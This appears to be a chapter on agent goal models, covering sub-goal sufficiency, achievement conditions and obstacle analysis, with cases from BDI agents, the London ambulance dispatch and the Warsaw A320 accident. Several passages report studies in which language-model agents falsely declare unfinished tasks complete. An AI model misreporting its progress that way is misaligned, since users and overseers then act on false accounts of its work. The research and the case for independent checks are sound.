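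To build a runtime goal model, an analyst first removes alternatives that the people involved don't want, such as texting employees. She then writes an expression for each remaining goal with sub-goals, giving the sequences of events the system may follow. The expression can require one sub-goal to come before another, let them overlap, allow repeats, make a sub-goal optional, or name a fallback. She also turns some influences between goals into constraints. For example, the system may book a convention centre only after it has retrieved the participants' calendars for that meeting. A separate tree records whether each particular goal is running, is waiting, has succeeded or has failed.

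For collecting timetables, the expression lets the system either retrieve online calendars or send e-mails, and requires it to phone the participants if the e-mails fail. In one scenario, an e-mail fails, so the goal of e-mailing participants fails. The goal of collecting timetables stays active because the system can still phone the participants, and it succeeds once the calls succeed. A plain OR-refinement would permit the calls but wouldn't show that the system must now make them.

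These additions let software check whether a run follows an allowed pattern, but not whether the pattern is sufficient. Dalpiaz and colleagues make processing a reply optional because some people never answer. If nobody answers, the goal of e-mailing participants still succeeds, so nothing prompts the system to phone anyone. Under the model's rules, "timetables collected" then also succeeds, even though the system has received no timetables. The design-time model required both sending e-mail and processing replies, so the added detail weakens the sub-goal. Runtime goal models also leave out soft goals, so they don't specify how to rank the remaining alternatives.

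### Plans with conditions attached

Agent programmers use plans to handle the choice among sub-goals. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) brought together the theory and practice of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, goals to achieve, and plans it has committed to. The programmer usually supplies the plans in advance (*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, 2020), and each plan has a context or precondition that determines when the agent may use it (*Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, 2026).

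*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming* (2011) describes how an agent chooses a plan in AgentSpeak, a BDI (belief-desire-intention) language. The agent picks an event, such as the adoption of a new goal. It finds the relevant plans, those written for that kind of event, and keeps the applicable ones, whose conditions hold according to its beliefs. A selection function then picks one of these. The semantics leaves that function open, so a programmer can rank plans by the resources they need, by their order in the library or in some other way. If no plan is applicable, a failure mechanism normally starts. When a chosen plan fails, BDI agents commonly try another.

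*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) writes a plan rule as φ[α]ψ, which means that plan α is a reasonable one to adopt for achieving ψ when the agent believes φ. This is weaker than entailment, because a reasonable plan may not be sufficient and the agent's belief may be false. Engineers can address the first problem by proving that the plan works when φ is true, but the agent may still be wrong about φ. Some BDI languages support this kind of verification, including Gwendolen, whose programs engineers can check with a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible runs for violations of a property.

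Trying another plan after a failure also makes the proof harder. Suppose the clinic program has a taxi plan and a bus plan, and the bus takes 50 minutes. At 8:45, when the bus would get the father there by 9:35, the program chooses the taxi. The driver cancels at 9:05, so the program switches to the bus, which now arrives at 9:55. If the bus plan's only condition is that buses are running, the plan is still applicable but no longer sufficient. Its condition should also require him to leave by 8:50. Any failed plan can use up time, money or goodwill that the next plan needs, so the proof for each alternative has to cover the state a failed attempt leaves behind.

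### When the choice preserves the guarantee

Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, applies Zave and Jackson's rule to a system that switches between alternatives. Engineers prepare several pairs of domain assumptions Kᵢ and a specification Sᵢ, and show that each pair entails the stated goal R:

Kᵢ, Sᵢ ⊢ R

A controller monitors the environment, finds the Kᵢ that matches it and runs the software for Sᵢ. As long as Kᵢ is true and the software meets Sᵢ, R follows. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chose, so when several Kᵢ match, it could pick the option that uses the fewest resources or pick at random, and R would still follow. A bad choice among them can only leave a soft goal unmet.

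The harm from a wrong estimate depends on whether the agent uses it to rank alternatives or to check that an alternative meets a requirement. If the meeting scheduler overrates its own schedules, people get a worse time slot but still get a meeting. If the agent chooses triangulation believing that it takes 15 seconds when it takes 30, the proof for that alternative doesn't apply. The same estimate can serve both purposes. If a trip to the clinic must take at most 40 minutes, estimating 30 minutes for a trip that takes 35 affects only the ranking, but estimating 35 for one that takes 45 makes the father late.

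When an unforeseen context matches none of the prepared assumptions, Chopra's controller keeps running whatever it was running before. This avoids erratic switching, but the system's current assumptions may no longer be true, and the rule doesn't require it to alert anyone. The pragmatic-goal algorithm at least returns nothing when it finds no plan.

Chopra also warns against treating every branch of a diagram as ready for use. If engineers built a system to satisfy one branch of an OR-refinement and that branch fails, the system can't switch to the other, because nobody engineered it to. An alternative is pre-verified only after someone has built it and proved it sufficient under its own assumptions.

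### Sub-goals that the agent writes itself

Language-model agents can write their own alternatives. An early design, SelfGoal, comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SELFGOAL*. It starts from a main goal, such as making the most profit in an auction, and builds a tree of sub-goals in ordinary language. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. Search: the model reads the current situation and the sub-goals at the ends of the branches, and selects the few that seem most useful.
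2. Act: it adds the selected sub-goals to its instructions and takes an action.
3. Decompose: it breaks the selected sub-goals down further in light of what happened. A program discards new sub-goals whose wording is too close to existing ones.

The tree stops growing after several rounds without a new sub-goal, and no step tests whether the sub-goals would together achieve the main goal. The similarity filter removes repetitive sub-goals but can't detect missing ones. Many of the sub-goals, such as "watch for bargains", have no achievement condition, so an agent could never truthfully report them as finished.

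SelfGoal still improved results when Yang and colleagues tested it on four games of competition and cooperation with seven language models, all now old. It had the best score in 26 of 28 comparisons with four other methods. In the two games where they compared ways of choosing sub-goals, the model's own choices did better than choices made at random or by text similarity. The quality of the candidates also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote the tree of sub-goals and the weaker GPT-3.5 played, the skill rating was 2.87 points higher in auctions and 3.10 higher in bargaining than when GPT-3.5 did both. But a higher average score doesn't show that satisfying the sub-goals guarantees the main goal in any particular run.

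Newer designs require the agent to justify its sub-goals. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a planner that proposes a small objective and an actor that carries it out. The planner must state the observed facts that make the objective feasible, separate them from uncertain assumptions, and explain how the actor can recognise completion. If the actor raises a problem, the planner keeps or revises the objective according to the evidence. Each sub-goal therefore has something like domain assumptions and an achievement condition. But the planner is instructed to choose an objective that "advances the overall task", which is a weaker test than sufficiency. It must also always propose an objective, so it can mention its uncertainty but, unlike the pragmatic-goal algorithm, can't answer that no sub-goal is suitable.

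*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that planning with sub-goals during the task raised the success rate of Google's Gemini on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of web tasks, by about 10 percentage points. However, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, finds that models' ability to complete long tasks reliably lags behind their single-step ability.

Some agents also have trouble choosing which sub-goal to pursue first. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tests six models that pick an agent's next action in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Some tasks have two sub-goals in a fixed order, such as heating an object and then putting it somewhere. The models tended to pursue the easier sub-goal before the one that had to come first. One model, JEV, completed 70.8 per cent of the tasks with two sub-goals and no fixed order, but at most 18.8 per cent of any type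 of task with a fixed order. The order probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because the strongest model completed 55.6 per cent of the cleaning tasks but only 18.8 per cent of the heating tasks, and both types have the same order of steps.

### Allowing only approved alternatives

One safeguard is to let an agent choose only among alternatives that engineers have already verified. Chopra's position supports this, since he holds that a system cannot adapt to a contingency it was not built to handle. He also called it absurd to suppose that a solution could reason about the problem it solves. This now looks wrong as a claim about what software can do, because language-model agents write workable plans for goals that no engineer anticipated. But his point about engineering still stands, because nobody has shown that a plan an agent has just written entails the goal.

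The restriction requires a large number of plans when the agent has to be ready for many situations. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes software that prepares a plan for every combination of certainty and uncertainty about where two agents are on a small grid. The software produced 11,025 plans for one of the agents. That number is consistent with a grid of three columns and four rows. An agent might be in any of 7 non-empty sets of columns and 15 non-empty sets of rows, which makes 105 combinations for one agent and 105² for two. By the same count, a third agent would raise the total to more than 1.1 million.

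Guimarães and colleagues' program checked all 32,768 combinations of 15 contexts within ten seconds for models of up to 300 goals, but only about 40 per cent in that time for models of up to 5,000. A designer can use such a search to find combinations that no approved alternative covers, but only among contexts that someone has listed. Lapouchnian and colleagues accept that designers can't identify every alternative in advance, and that better ones may appear later. They still favour exploring alternatives at design time because finding new ones at run time is complex and error-prone.

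One compromise is to let the agent generate a plan only when no designer-written plan fits. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) describes an agent that looks first for a designer-written plan. If none matches, a planner that allows for uncertainty generates one, and the agent stores it for later use. This order is sensible, but the matching rule needs care because the agent can choose, among the designer-written plans for its current intentions, the one whose condition it considers most likely, even if that condition is probably false. For example, if it gives three plans' conditions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it runs the plan with the 0.4 condition. Storing a generated plan doesn't verify it.

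Prepared sub-goals can also make language-model agents perform better. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) studies reusable packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. Handing a package to a separate subagent worked better than loading its instructions into the main agent, provided that the package had a clear contract for its inputs and outputs and explained how to fulfil it. The contract doesn't guarantee that the subagent will succeed, but an engineer can check whether the subagent has fulfilled it.

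Whether the agent should be allowed to invent plans in the remaining cases depends on how much worse an unnoticed failure is than an open refusal. Suppose an invented plan achieves the main goal four times out of five, and the agent reports success every time. If a refusal does 1 unit of harm and an unnoticed failure does *c* units, inventing a plan does 0.2*c* units of harm on average, so it is better than refusing only when *c* is below 5. If an agent may use both kinds of plan, its reports should identify which sub-goals came from an approved set, since the designer can't rely on the same proof for the others.

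## Checking the main goal as well as the sub-goals

An agent that writes its own sub-goals usually can't prove that achieving them guarantees the main goal. But after carrying out its plan, it can test whether the main goal has been achieved. To make this possible, the main goal needs an achievement condition, which tests the state of the world rather than the progress of a plan.

### Finishing a plan and reaching a state

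*Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems* names performance, achievement and maintenance goals as types studied in the literature. A performance goal, or perform-goal, succeeds when the agent finishes a plan for it. An achievement goal, or achieve-goal, succeeds only when a condition on the world holds. A maintenance goal requires a condition to stay true. In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) say that earlier work focused mostly on achievement goals, which they describe as states that the agent wants to reach.

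"Vacuum the living room" could be either a perform-goal or an achieve-goal. As a perform-goal, it succeeds once the robot has driven its route, even if the bag was full and the robot picked up nothing. As an achieve-goal whose condition is a clean floor, it succeeds only if that condition is met, which can happen without any vacuuming if somebody has already swept.

The type of goal also affects what the agent should do next. An agent with a perform-goal can drop it when the plan finishes, but would try again if the plan broke off halfway. An agent with an achieve-goal can stop if the condition is true, even if the plan broke off halfway. If the plan finishes and the condition is false, the agent should look for another plan.

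Perform-goals are the right choice when the designer wants the action itself, such as greeting a visitor. They may also be the only choice when the agent can't observe the result. A program that e-mails a reminder can confirm that it sent the message but perhaps not that anyone read it. It is a mistake to treat the success of a perform-goal as the success of an achieve-goal. The clinic program makes this mistake if it finishes the perform-goal "book a taxi" and counts the achieve-goal "taxi at the door" as met.

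### The cleaning robot

Morandini, Penserini and Perini (2009) gave rules for goals with sub-goals in *Operational Semantics of Goal Models in Adaptive Agents*. An operational semantics defines, step by step, how a program moves from one state to the next. Under their rules, a parent goal can have its own achievement condition, so its success doesn't depend only on its sub-goals.

Their example is a robot that has to clean a room and can use dry cleaning or wet cleaning. One run goes as follows:

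1. The robot adopts the parent goal of a clean room and chooses dry cleaning as its sub-goal.
2. Dry cleaning succeeds. The parent's success is only provisional, because the robot hasn't yet tested the parent's own condition.
3. The robot tests the condition and finds that the room is still dirty. The parent goal stays open, and the robot tries wet cleaning.
4. Wet cleaning fails.
5. The robot tests the parent's condition again. The room is now clean, so the parent goal succeeds.

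Both results are plausible. Suppose there is dried coffee on the floor. As a perform-goal, dry cleaning succeeds once the robot has covered the whole floor, even if the coffee remains. As an achieve-goal, it could also succeed if its condition were only that no loose dust remains. Wet cleaning could fail in a clean room if the robot washes the floor but the valve jams when it tries to empty the water tank, the last step of its plan.

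The second step of the run shows that a sub-goal can succeed without achieving its parent goal. In a plain OR-refinement, the parent goal would have counted as achieved as soon as dry cleaning succeeded, and the robot would have left the room dirty and reported it as clean.

The last two steps show that a sub-goal's success isn't necessary either, since the parent goal succeeds directly after wet cleaning fails. Dry cleaning had already succeeded in this example, but if the robot had started with wet cleaning and the same valve had jammed, the room could have been clean without any sub-goal succeeding. A robot that checked only its sub-goals would then have gone on to dry-clean a room that was already clean.

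A designer who sees only the two sub-goal reports in this run would take "dry cleaning succeeded" to mean the room is clean when it is dirty, and "wet cleaning failed" to mean it is dirty when it is clean. Both reports are accurate, so detecting the sub-goals more accurately wouldn't help.

Acting on a false report of failure can do more harm than leaving a room uncleaned. The agent paid Alex twice in one run because it acted on a false error message, whereas in the other run it first checked whether Alex had been paid.

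### What a direct check adds

Morandini and colleagues advise designers to give sub-goals conditions at least as strong as the parent goal's, but admit that designers often can't ensure this.

Following the advice would make each branch a complete refinement when the sub-goals are alternatives, such as dry and wet cleaning. If dry cleaning counted as successful only when the floor had no dirt of any kind, it couldn't have succeeded with coffee on the floor. For an AND-refinement, the advice makes sense only for the sub-goals taken together. Neither "taxi at the door" nor "father ready" entails that the father reaches the clinic, and if one of them did, the other would be redundant.

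A designer can satisfy the advice by copying the parent's condition into every alternative, so that dry cleaning, for example, succeeds only if the room is clean. This does no harm, but it only moves the parent's check down one level, and it isn't always possible. At nine o'clock the clinic program can test whether a taxi is at the door, but not whether the father will arrive by 9:40. Designers also reuse sub-goals, and a dry-cleaning condition that is strong enough for a garage may be too weak for a hospital ward.

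When sub-goals fall short in this way, the designer can use a shorter argument based on the parent goal's own condition. If the agent reports the stated goal S as achieved only when S holds, then the report implies S, and by adequacy S implies the intended goal I. This argument doesn't need the premises of sufficiency, true assumptions and joint satisfaction. Whether the program forgot a sub-goal, a water main burst, or the taxi left before the father came down, he isn't at the clinic at 9:40, and a correct check will detect that.

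However, a check only shows afterwards whether S holds, whereas a proof lets the designer know in advance that S will hold if certain premises are true. With a check, she still depends on good sub-goals to achieve S. The check's usefulness therefore depends on what the agent can still do if S doesn't hold. The robot can clean the room again, but if the father has missed his 9:40 appointment, a check at ten is too late for him to attend it.

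An earlier check leaves more time to react but gives weaker evidence that the main goal will be met. At 9:05 the program could check whether the father is in a moving taxi. If he isn't, it can still call another one. If he is, the program has to assume something about traffic to infer that he will arrive on time, so it is again inferring success at the main goal from a sub-goal.

Some goals can't be tested at the end. One example is the maintenance goal that a train's doors stay closed while it is moving. The doors may be in the correct state at the terminus even though they were open for a minute on the way. The system has to monitor such a condition throughout the run, or keep a record that someone can check afterwards. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014) cover both achievement and maintenance goals in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*. They argue that an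 agent in an unpredictable environment needs to evaluate regularly whether its current goals are still the most appropriate.

### When the agent is wrong about the main goal

The robot checks the parent goal's condition against its own beliefs. If its camera can't see the stain under the sofa, it believes that the room is clean, so the condition evaluates to true and the parent goal succeeds even though the room is dirty. The premise of correct detection is still needed, but it now applies to the main goal instead of the sub-goals.

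An imperfect check can still help a lot. Suppose dry cleaning leaves 20 rooms out of 100 dirty, and the camera misses the dirt in one dirty room out of ten. Without a check on the parent goal, the robot wrongly reports 20 rooms as clean, but with the check it wrongly reports only about 2, before it tries another method in the other 18.

This calculation assumes that the camera is no more likely to miss dirt in the rooms where cleaning failed. If the robot also steers by that camera, the dirt it leaves behind is mostly dirt it can't see. In the worst case, the check misses all 20 dirty rooms. A different kind of sensor, or a person who looks under the sofa, would help more than a second look through the same camera.

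The opposite error is less serious. If the robot mistakes a shadow for a stain, it only wastes time cleaning a clean room again.

A language-model agent can report that a task is complete when it isn't. Many of these agents run in a loop that ends when the model signals that it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run on a telecom support benchmark in which the task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps and the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. The model declared the task done anyway, and the software stopped the loop. A line of code comparing the two speeds would have kept the loop running.

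To find out how often models misreport, Wang and colleagues built a test called StageIF. It has twelve scripted scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support. In one example, a user asks an assistant to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has moved but before anyone has notified them, and the model has to say whether it still needs information, is ready to act, has done part of the task, or has finished. A program works out the correct answer from the state of the simulated system before it reads the model's reply.

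Wang and colleagues measured how often models reported a whole task as complete when one step was unfinished. In one condition, the model had the tool for that step and was responsible for it. In the other, the researchers withdrew the tool and assigned the step to another system. Although the task was equally unfinished in both conditions, the rate of false reports rose from 6.2 per cent in the first to 64.4 per cent in the second, across nine deployments (each a model together with the way it is served).

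Wang and colleagues set up a situation that invites the mistake, so the figure of 64.4 per cent isn't an error rate for ordinary use. They also changed two things at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. One plausible explanation is that the models took "complete" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves. If so, they were reporting on a different goal from the one the designer asked about. The assistant had done its part in moving the meeting, but the participants still didn't know about the change. Agents that hand work to one another run into this situation all the time, so the result matters even if it doesn't generalise to agents working alone.

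Under more ordinary conditions, models often make the opposite error and report a stage that the task has already passed. Wang and colleagues also ran models on the telecom benchmark, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, and asked them to end every message with a stage label. For the five deployments that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong but well-formed labels at that point were errors of this kind. The other 10 to 18 per cent indicated completion too early.

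Some newer models label progress accurately in the middle of a task but tend to understate it at the end. After Wang and colleagues removed a wrapper that their strict parser rejected, GPT-6 Astra gave the right label at all mid-task checkpoints, but at only 48.1 per cent of those where the task was complete. All its wrong labels at completion named an earlier stage. Those errors don't threaten the guarantee, but a designer who waits for a report of success may never get one.

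In a further test, eight deployments worked through the scripted scenarios from start to finish. When the loop depended on the model's own stage labels, only 1.6 per cent of runs stopped because the model signalled completion too early, while 22.7 per cent stopped because it left the label out. The gap between 1.6 and 64.4 per cent suggests that a designer shouldn't assume an error rate from one set-up will hold in another.

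Wang and colleagues also couldn't fix the reports with simple changes to the prompt. Telling the model which stage it was in didn't generally close the gap between its reports during a task and at the end, and a reminder improved accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points. They conclude that where software can read the state of the task independently, it should check the model's report against that state. For the designer, this means having a program, rather than the model, evaluate the main goal's achievement condition wherever a program can.

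Web agents can make the same kind of false claim. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt 165 tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. The agent kept a written memory that included an estimate of its progress. After human review, 102 runs still counted as failures, and in 7 of them the agent had recorded 100 per cent completion.

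The agent claimed full completion in only seven of the 102 failed runs, but a designer who reads such a claim needs to know what share of these claims come from failed runs. If all 63 successful runs also claimed full completion, that share would be 7 out of 70, or 10 per cent. If fewer did, it would be higher. Gan and colleagues could extract a progress estimate for only 91 of the 165 tasks, so the number of successful runs that claimed full completion may well be lower than 63.

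### How often tasks fail after every sub-goal succeeds

The cleaning robot example shows that an agent can complete a sub-goal and miss the main goal, but an invented example can't show how often that happens. To measure it, a researcher would take the runs in which the agent completed every sub-goal and count how many still failed the task. Several benchmarks now score both sub-goals and tasks, but their published figures don't include this count.

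*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes 140 tasks that require an agent to use several applications on a Mac. Each task has two to seven checkpoints, which correspond to its key sub-goals. A task to create a calendar with three events, for example, has one checkpoint for the calendar and one for each event. GPT-5.4, working only from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, passed 64.1 per cent of checkpoints but only 48.6 per cent of tasks. This gap does not show that an agent can meet every sub-goal and still fail the main goal.

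Under the benchmark's rules, a task passes exactly when all its checkpoints pass, so no run can pass every checkpoint and fail the task. The gap of 15.5 points comes entirely from failed tasks in which the agent reached some sub-goals but not others. If the checkpoint score is an average over tasks, the agent passed an average of about 30 per cent of the checkpoints in each failed task (15.5 divided by the 51.4 per cent of tasks that failed). Checkpoint scores help show where an agent gets stuck, but they don't measure whether the sub-goals were sufficient.

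An agent can also pass checkpoints without achieving anything, because some checkpoints test that it hasn't damaged existing files or settings. Two small models couldn't operate one of the agent frameworks at all and failed every task in it, but still scored 4.9 per cent on checkpoints.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) come closer in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, because they judged the task separately from its sub-goals. They used 104 tasks on live websites. Each task had a plan of about three sub-goals based on the work of human experts, and language models also wrote their own plans. An agent carried out the sub-goals one at a time. After each one, a language model used the page and the history of actions to judge whether the agent had achieved it. At the end, a language model judged whether the agent had done what the user originally asked.

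Aghzal and colleagues measured the share of individual sub-goals completed, the share of plans with every sub-goal completed, and the share of tasks that succeeded. The first is normally higher than the second because one unfinished sub-goal leaves a plan incomplete. For example, an agent that completes each of three sub-goals 73 per cent of the time, independently of the others, completes all three about 39 per cent of the time.

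With the human plans and OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, the agent completed 38.5 per cent of plans and succeeded at 36.4 per cent of tasks. The two figures are so close that completing the plan might seem to be almost the same as completing the task. But they are totals, and they don't show whether the same runs are behind both. Out of 104 tasks, they correspond to about 40 completed plans and 38 successful tasks, and these could overlap almost entirely or not at all:

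| | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All sub-goals completed, task succeeded | 38 | 0 |
| All sub-goals completed, task failed | 2 | 40 |
| Some sub-goal unfinished, task succeeded | 0 | 38 |
| Some sub-goal unfinished, task failed | 64 | 26 |
| Failure rate when all sub-goals were completed | 5% | 100% |

The truth is probably much closer to the left column, since it would be very odd if finishing a sensible plan never led to success. Still, the published totals are consistent with any failure rate from 5 to 100 per cent. The robot's dry cleaning belongs in the second row, and its wet cleaning would belong in the third if it had been the robot's only attempt.

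The judges' errors add to the uncertainty. Aghzal and colleagues checked 50 judgements of each kind by hand and agreed with 41 of those about sub-goals and 43 of those about whole tasks. If each sub-goal judgement were right 82 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three judgements for a plan would be right only about 55 per cent of the time. With errors this frequent, a difference of two tasks means little. GPT-5 nano also judged its own work, so if it misread a page while acting, it could misread it the same way while judging.

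One of their examples shows how an agent could complete a plan without completing the task. The user asks for the deals available at a particular amusement park. The human plan is to go to the park's page and then to the section that sells tickets. An agent could do both without telling the user about any deals.

The results also show why a higher rate of completed sub-goals isn't enough to establish that an agent has improved. When a plan failed, the agent could write a new one after exploring the site. The new plans resembled the human plans less, but the agent completed more of their sub-goals. An agent could do that just by choosing easier sub-goals. In these experiments task success also rose, so the new plans must have been better in some way that mattered to the user, which the sub-goal completion rate alone couldn't have shown.

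In their audit, Gan and colleagues broke each task into sub-goals that a reviewer could verify from screenshots and page states. They examined 40 failed runs in which the agent had used all 25 of its allowed actions. In 8 of these runs, the agent reached at least 80 per cent of the sub-goals at some point, but it never reached all of them in any of the 40. The highest share reached in each run averaged 56.2 per cent.

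This isn't evidence that completing sub-goals guarantees success, because the auditors derived their sub-goals from the user's instruction and the benchmark's test for success. A run that satisfied all of them would almost automatically count as a success. An agent's own list may be shorter. In one task, an agent asked to produce a sales report for February entered the right dates but stopped without running the report. If its plan was only to find the report page and enter the dates, it completed every sub-goal it had set itself, but the auditors would count running the report as an unfinished sub-goal. The choice of runs matters too, because an agent that believes it has completed its sub-goals usually stops before it runs out of actions.

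Even the test of the main goal can be wrong. In the same set of runs, the benchmark's automatic evaluator accepted 51 of the 165 tasks, and human reviewers found 12 more that the agent had completed. The evaluator had often rejected correct answers because of their format. Such corrections raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points across four set-ups with GPT-5.5. If a researcher counted those runs as failures, sufficient sub-goals would look insufficient. Gan and colleagues reviewed only runs that the evaluator had failed, so they couldn't find runs that it had wrongly passed, which are the more dangerous error.

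A study could measure the missing figure with methods that these researchers already use. It would record the sub-goals that the agent chose, check each one against the state of the website or computer, and test the main goal separately rather than by adding up those checks. It would also need many runs. If an agent completed all its sub-goals in each of 40 runs and never failed the main goal, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

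## Assumptions about the world that fail at run time

An agent can complete every sub-goal and still miss the main goal because an assumption behind its plan turns out to be false, as when traffic delays the father's taxi. A check at the end may come too late to help, but engineers can look for doubtful assumptions before the run, and software can test some of them while the agent is running.

### What counts as an obstacle

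An obstacle is a condition under which a goal fails. For van Lamsweerde and Letier, O is an obstacle to a goal G if it passes two tests, where Dom again stands for the known properties of the domain:

- Obstruction: O, Dom ⊨ ¬G. The obstacle and the domain properties together entail that the goal fails.
- Consistency: O, Dom ⊭ false. The obstacle doesn't contradict the domain properties, so it could actually happen.

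The second test rules out dangers that can't occur. In one of their examples, an alarm must sound whenever a device is running and its pressure is too low. An alarm that stays silent during start-up would defeat this goal if the device could be starting up and running at the same time. If the device can never be in both modes at once, this combination isn't an obstacle.

Assumptions can have obstacles too. For example, a burst water main is an obstacle to the assumption that "the drive takes at most forty minutes". If it occurs, the premise that the assumptions are true no longer holds.

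A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete if the goal holds whenever none of them occurs:

¬O₁, ..., ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

A complete set of obstacles covers everything the designer has to rule out, but only relative to Dom, which is what engineers know about the domain. A complete set can therefore still leave out the obstacle that occurs.

### Finding obstacles by working backwards

Engineers can derive obstacles from the goal itself. For a goal of the form "whenever C, eventually T", the procedure is as follows:

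1. Negate the goal. At some point C is true, and T never becomes true afterwards.
2. Find a condition P that T requires, using what is known about the domain.
3. Replace "T never becomes true" with "P never becomes true". The result is a candidate obstacle.
4. Ask what P requires in turn, and repeat until the obstacle is concrete enough to picture and to do something about.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply this to the goal that people attend a meeting if they are meant to come, know about it and find the time and place convenient. The negation of this goal is that such a person never attends. People can attend only if the meeting takes place and still suits them on the day, so one obstacle is that someone keeps postponing the meeting, and another is that something comes up at the last minute. People also have to remember the right date, so a third obstacle is that they get the date wrong.

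Colin Potts had earlier found 17 obstacles for the same meeting scheduler by thinking through scenarios informally. Van Lamsweerde and Letier derived all 17 and about a dozen more. They also offer a quicker checklist. For any fact that an agent relies on, the information may be missing, late or wrong. Wrong information may be out of date, in the wrong units or about a different object.

### The London ambulance failures

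London's computer-aided ambulance dispatch system failed badly twice, in October and November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the public inquiry's report and derived obstacles to those goals to see whether their method would have exposed the problems.

One goal was that a mobilised ambulance no more than 11 minutes away reaches the scene within 11 minutes. To do so, the ambulance must stay assigned to that incident and keep getting closer. Negating these conditions gives two obstacles: the ambulance loses its assignment, or it stops or heads the wrong way. Further analysis gives more specific causes, such as a crew that confuses two locations, a breakdown, a traffic jam or a crew in an unfamiliar part of the city.

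Another obstacle was that a crew responds in a different ambulance from the one the system has allocated. This happened in 1992, and the system's records then no longer matched the vehicles on the road. Van Lamsweerde and Letier list several ways to deal with it:

| Strategy | What would change |
|---|---|
| Prevent the obstacle | An automatic system stops an ambulance from leaving the station without a mobilisation order on its own data terminal |
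| Change the domain | Printed orders no longer give the location, so a crew has to read it from the terminal in the allocated ambulance |
| Substitute another goal | The order goes to the station, and the crews choose which ambulance to take |
| Reduce the obstacle | Managers reward crews for taking the right ambulance or penalise them for taking another |
| Mitigate the effects | The crew reports the switch to the radio operator, who corrects the records |

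Engineers can also weaken a goal that was too ideal, add a goal to restore the original one after it fails, or accept the risk. The right choice depends on how likely the obstacle is and how much harm it would do. A remedy can introduce new obstacles. For example, if only the terminal gives the location, the crew won't know where to go when the terminal breaks.

The tables of obstacles to the mobilisation goals have 35 main entries, and 8 of them match something that happened in 1992, such as radio blackspots and crews who didn't press their status buttons. The other 27 are mostly things that could have gone wrong but didn't. The match shows that the obstacles follow from the goals by fairly ordinary steps. It doesn't show that engineers would have found these obstacles in advance, because Van Lamsweerde and Letier knew about the failures when they did the analysis.

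### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft had three means of braking: spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift; thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards; and wheel brakes. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions under which each would work:

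| Means of braking | Condition |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | A load of at least 6,300 kg compresses the shock absorber on each main landing gear, or the wheels on both gears turn faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main gears are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main gears turn faster than 80 per cent of a computed reference speed |

Such conditions keep a crew from deploying spoilers or reversers in the air. The software can't sense directly whether the aircraft is on the runway, so it relies on loads and wheel speeds. For the reversers, the argument has this form:

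- Goal: whenever the aircraft is rolling along the runway, the crew can use the reversers.
- Specification: whenever both shock absorbers are compressed, the crew can use the reversers.
- Assumption: whenever the aircraft is rolling along the runway, both shock absorbers are compressed.

The assumption and the specification entail the goal. But that evening the crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right main gear touched down first. The flight recorder shows what followed:

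| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches down |
| 4 | 1,110 m | 164 knots | Crew has selected full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
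| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The assumption was false for the first nine seconds. The software met its specification by keeping the reversers locked, but the crew needed them and couldn't override the lock.

Working backwards from the assumption leads directly to this obstacle. A shock absorber registers contact only if it carries enough weight, so the assumption fails if the aircraft is on the runway with too little weight on one side. That can happen if the aircraft lands on one gear, or if it is moving so fast that the wings still carry much of its weight. Both happened at Warsaw. The spoilers would have pushed the aircraft down onto its wheels, but they couldn't extend until the shock absorbers were already carrying enough weight.

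The spoilers had an alternative condition based on wheel speed. But a wheel doesn't spin up until it touches the runway, and it may not spin up properly if it slides on a film of water (aquaplaning). The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation concluded that aquaplaning affected the aircraft at various stages, probably from the start. A fast landing on a wet runway could therefore prevent both conditions from being met, which made the second a poor backup for the first.

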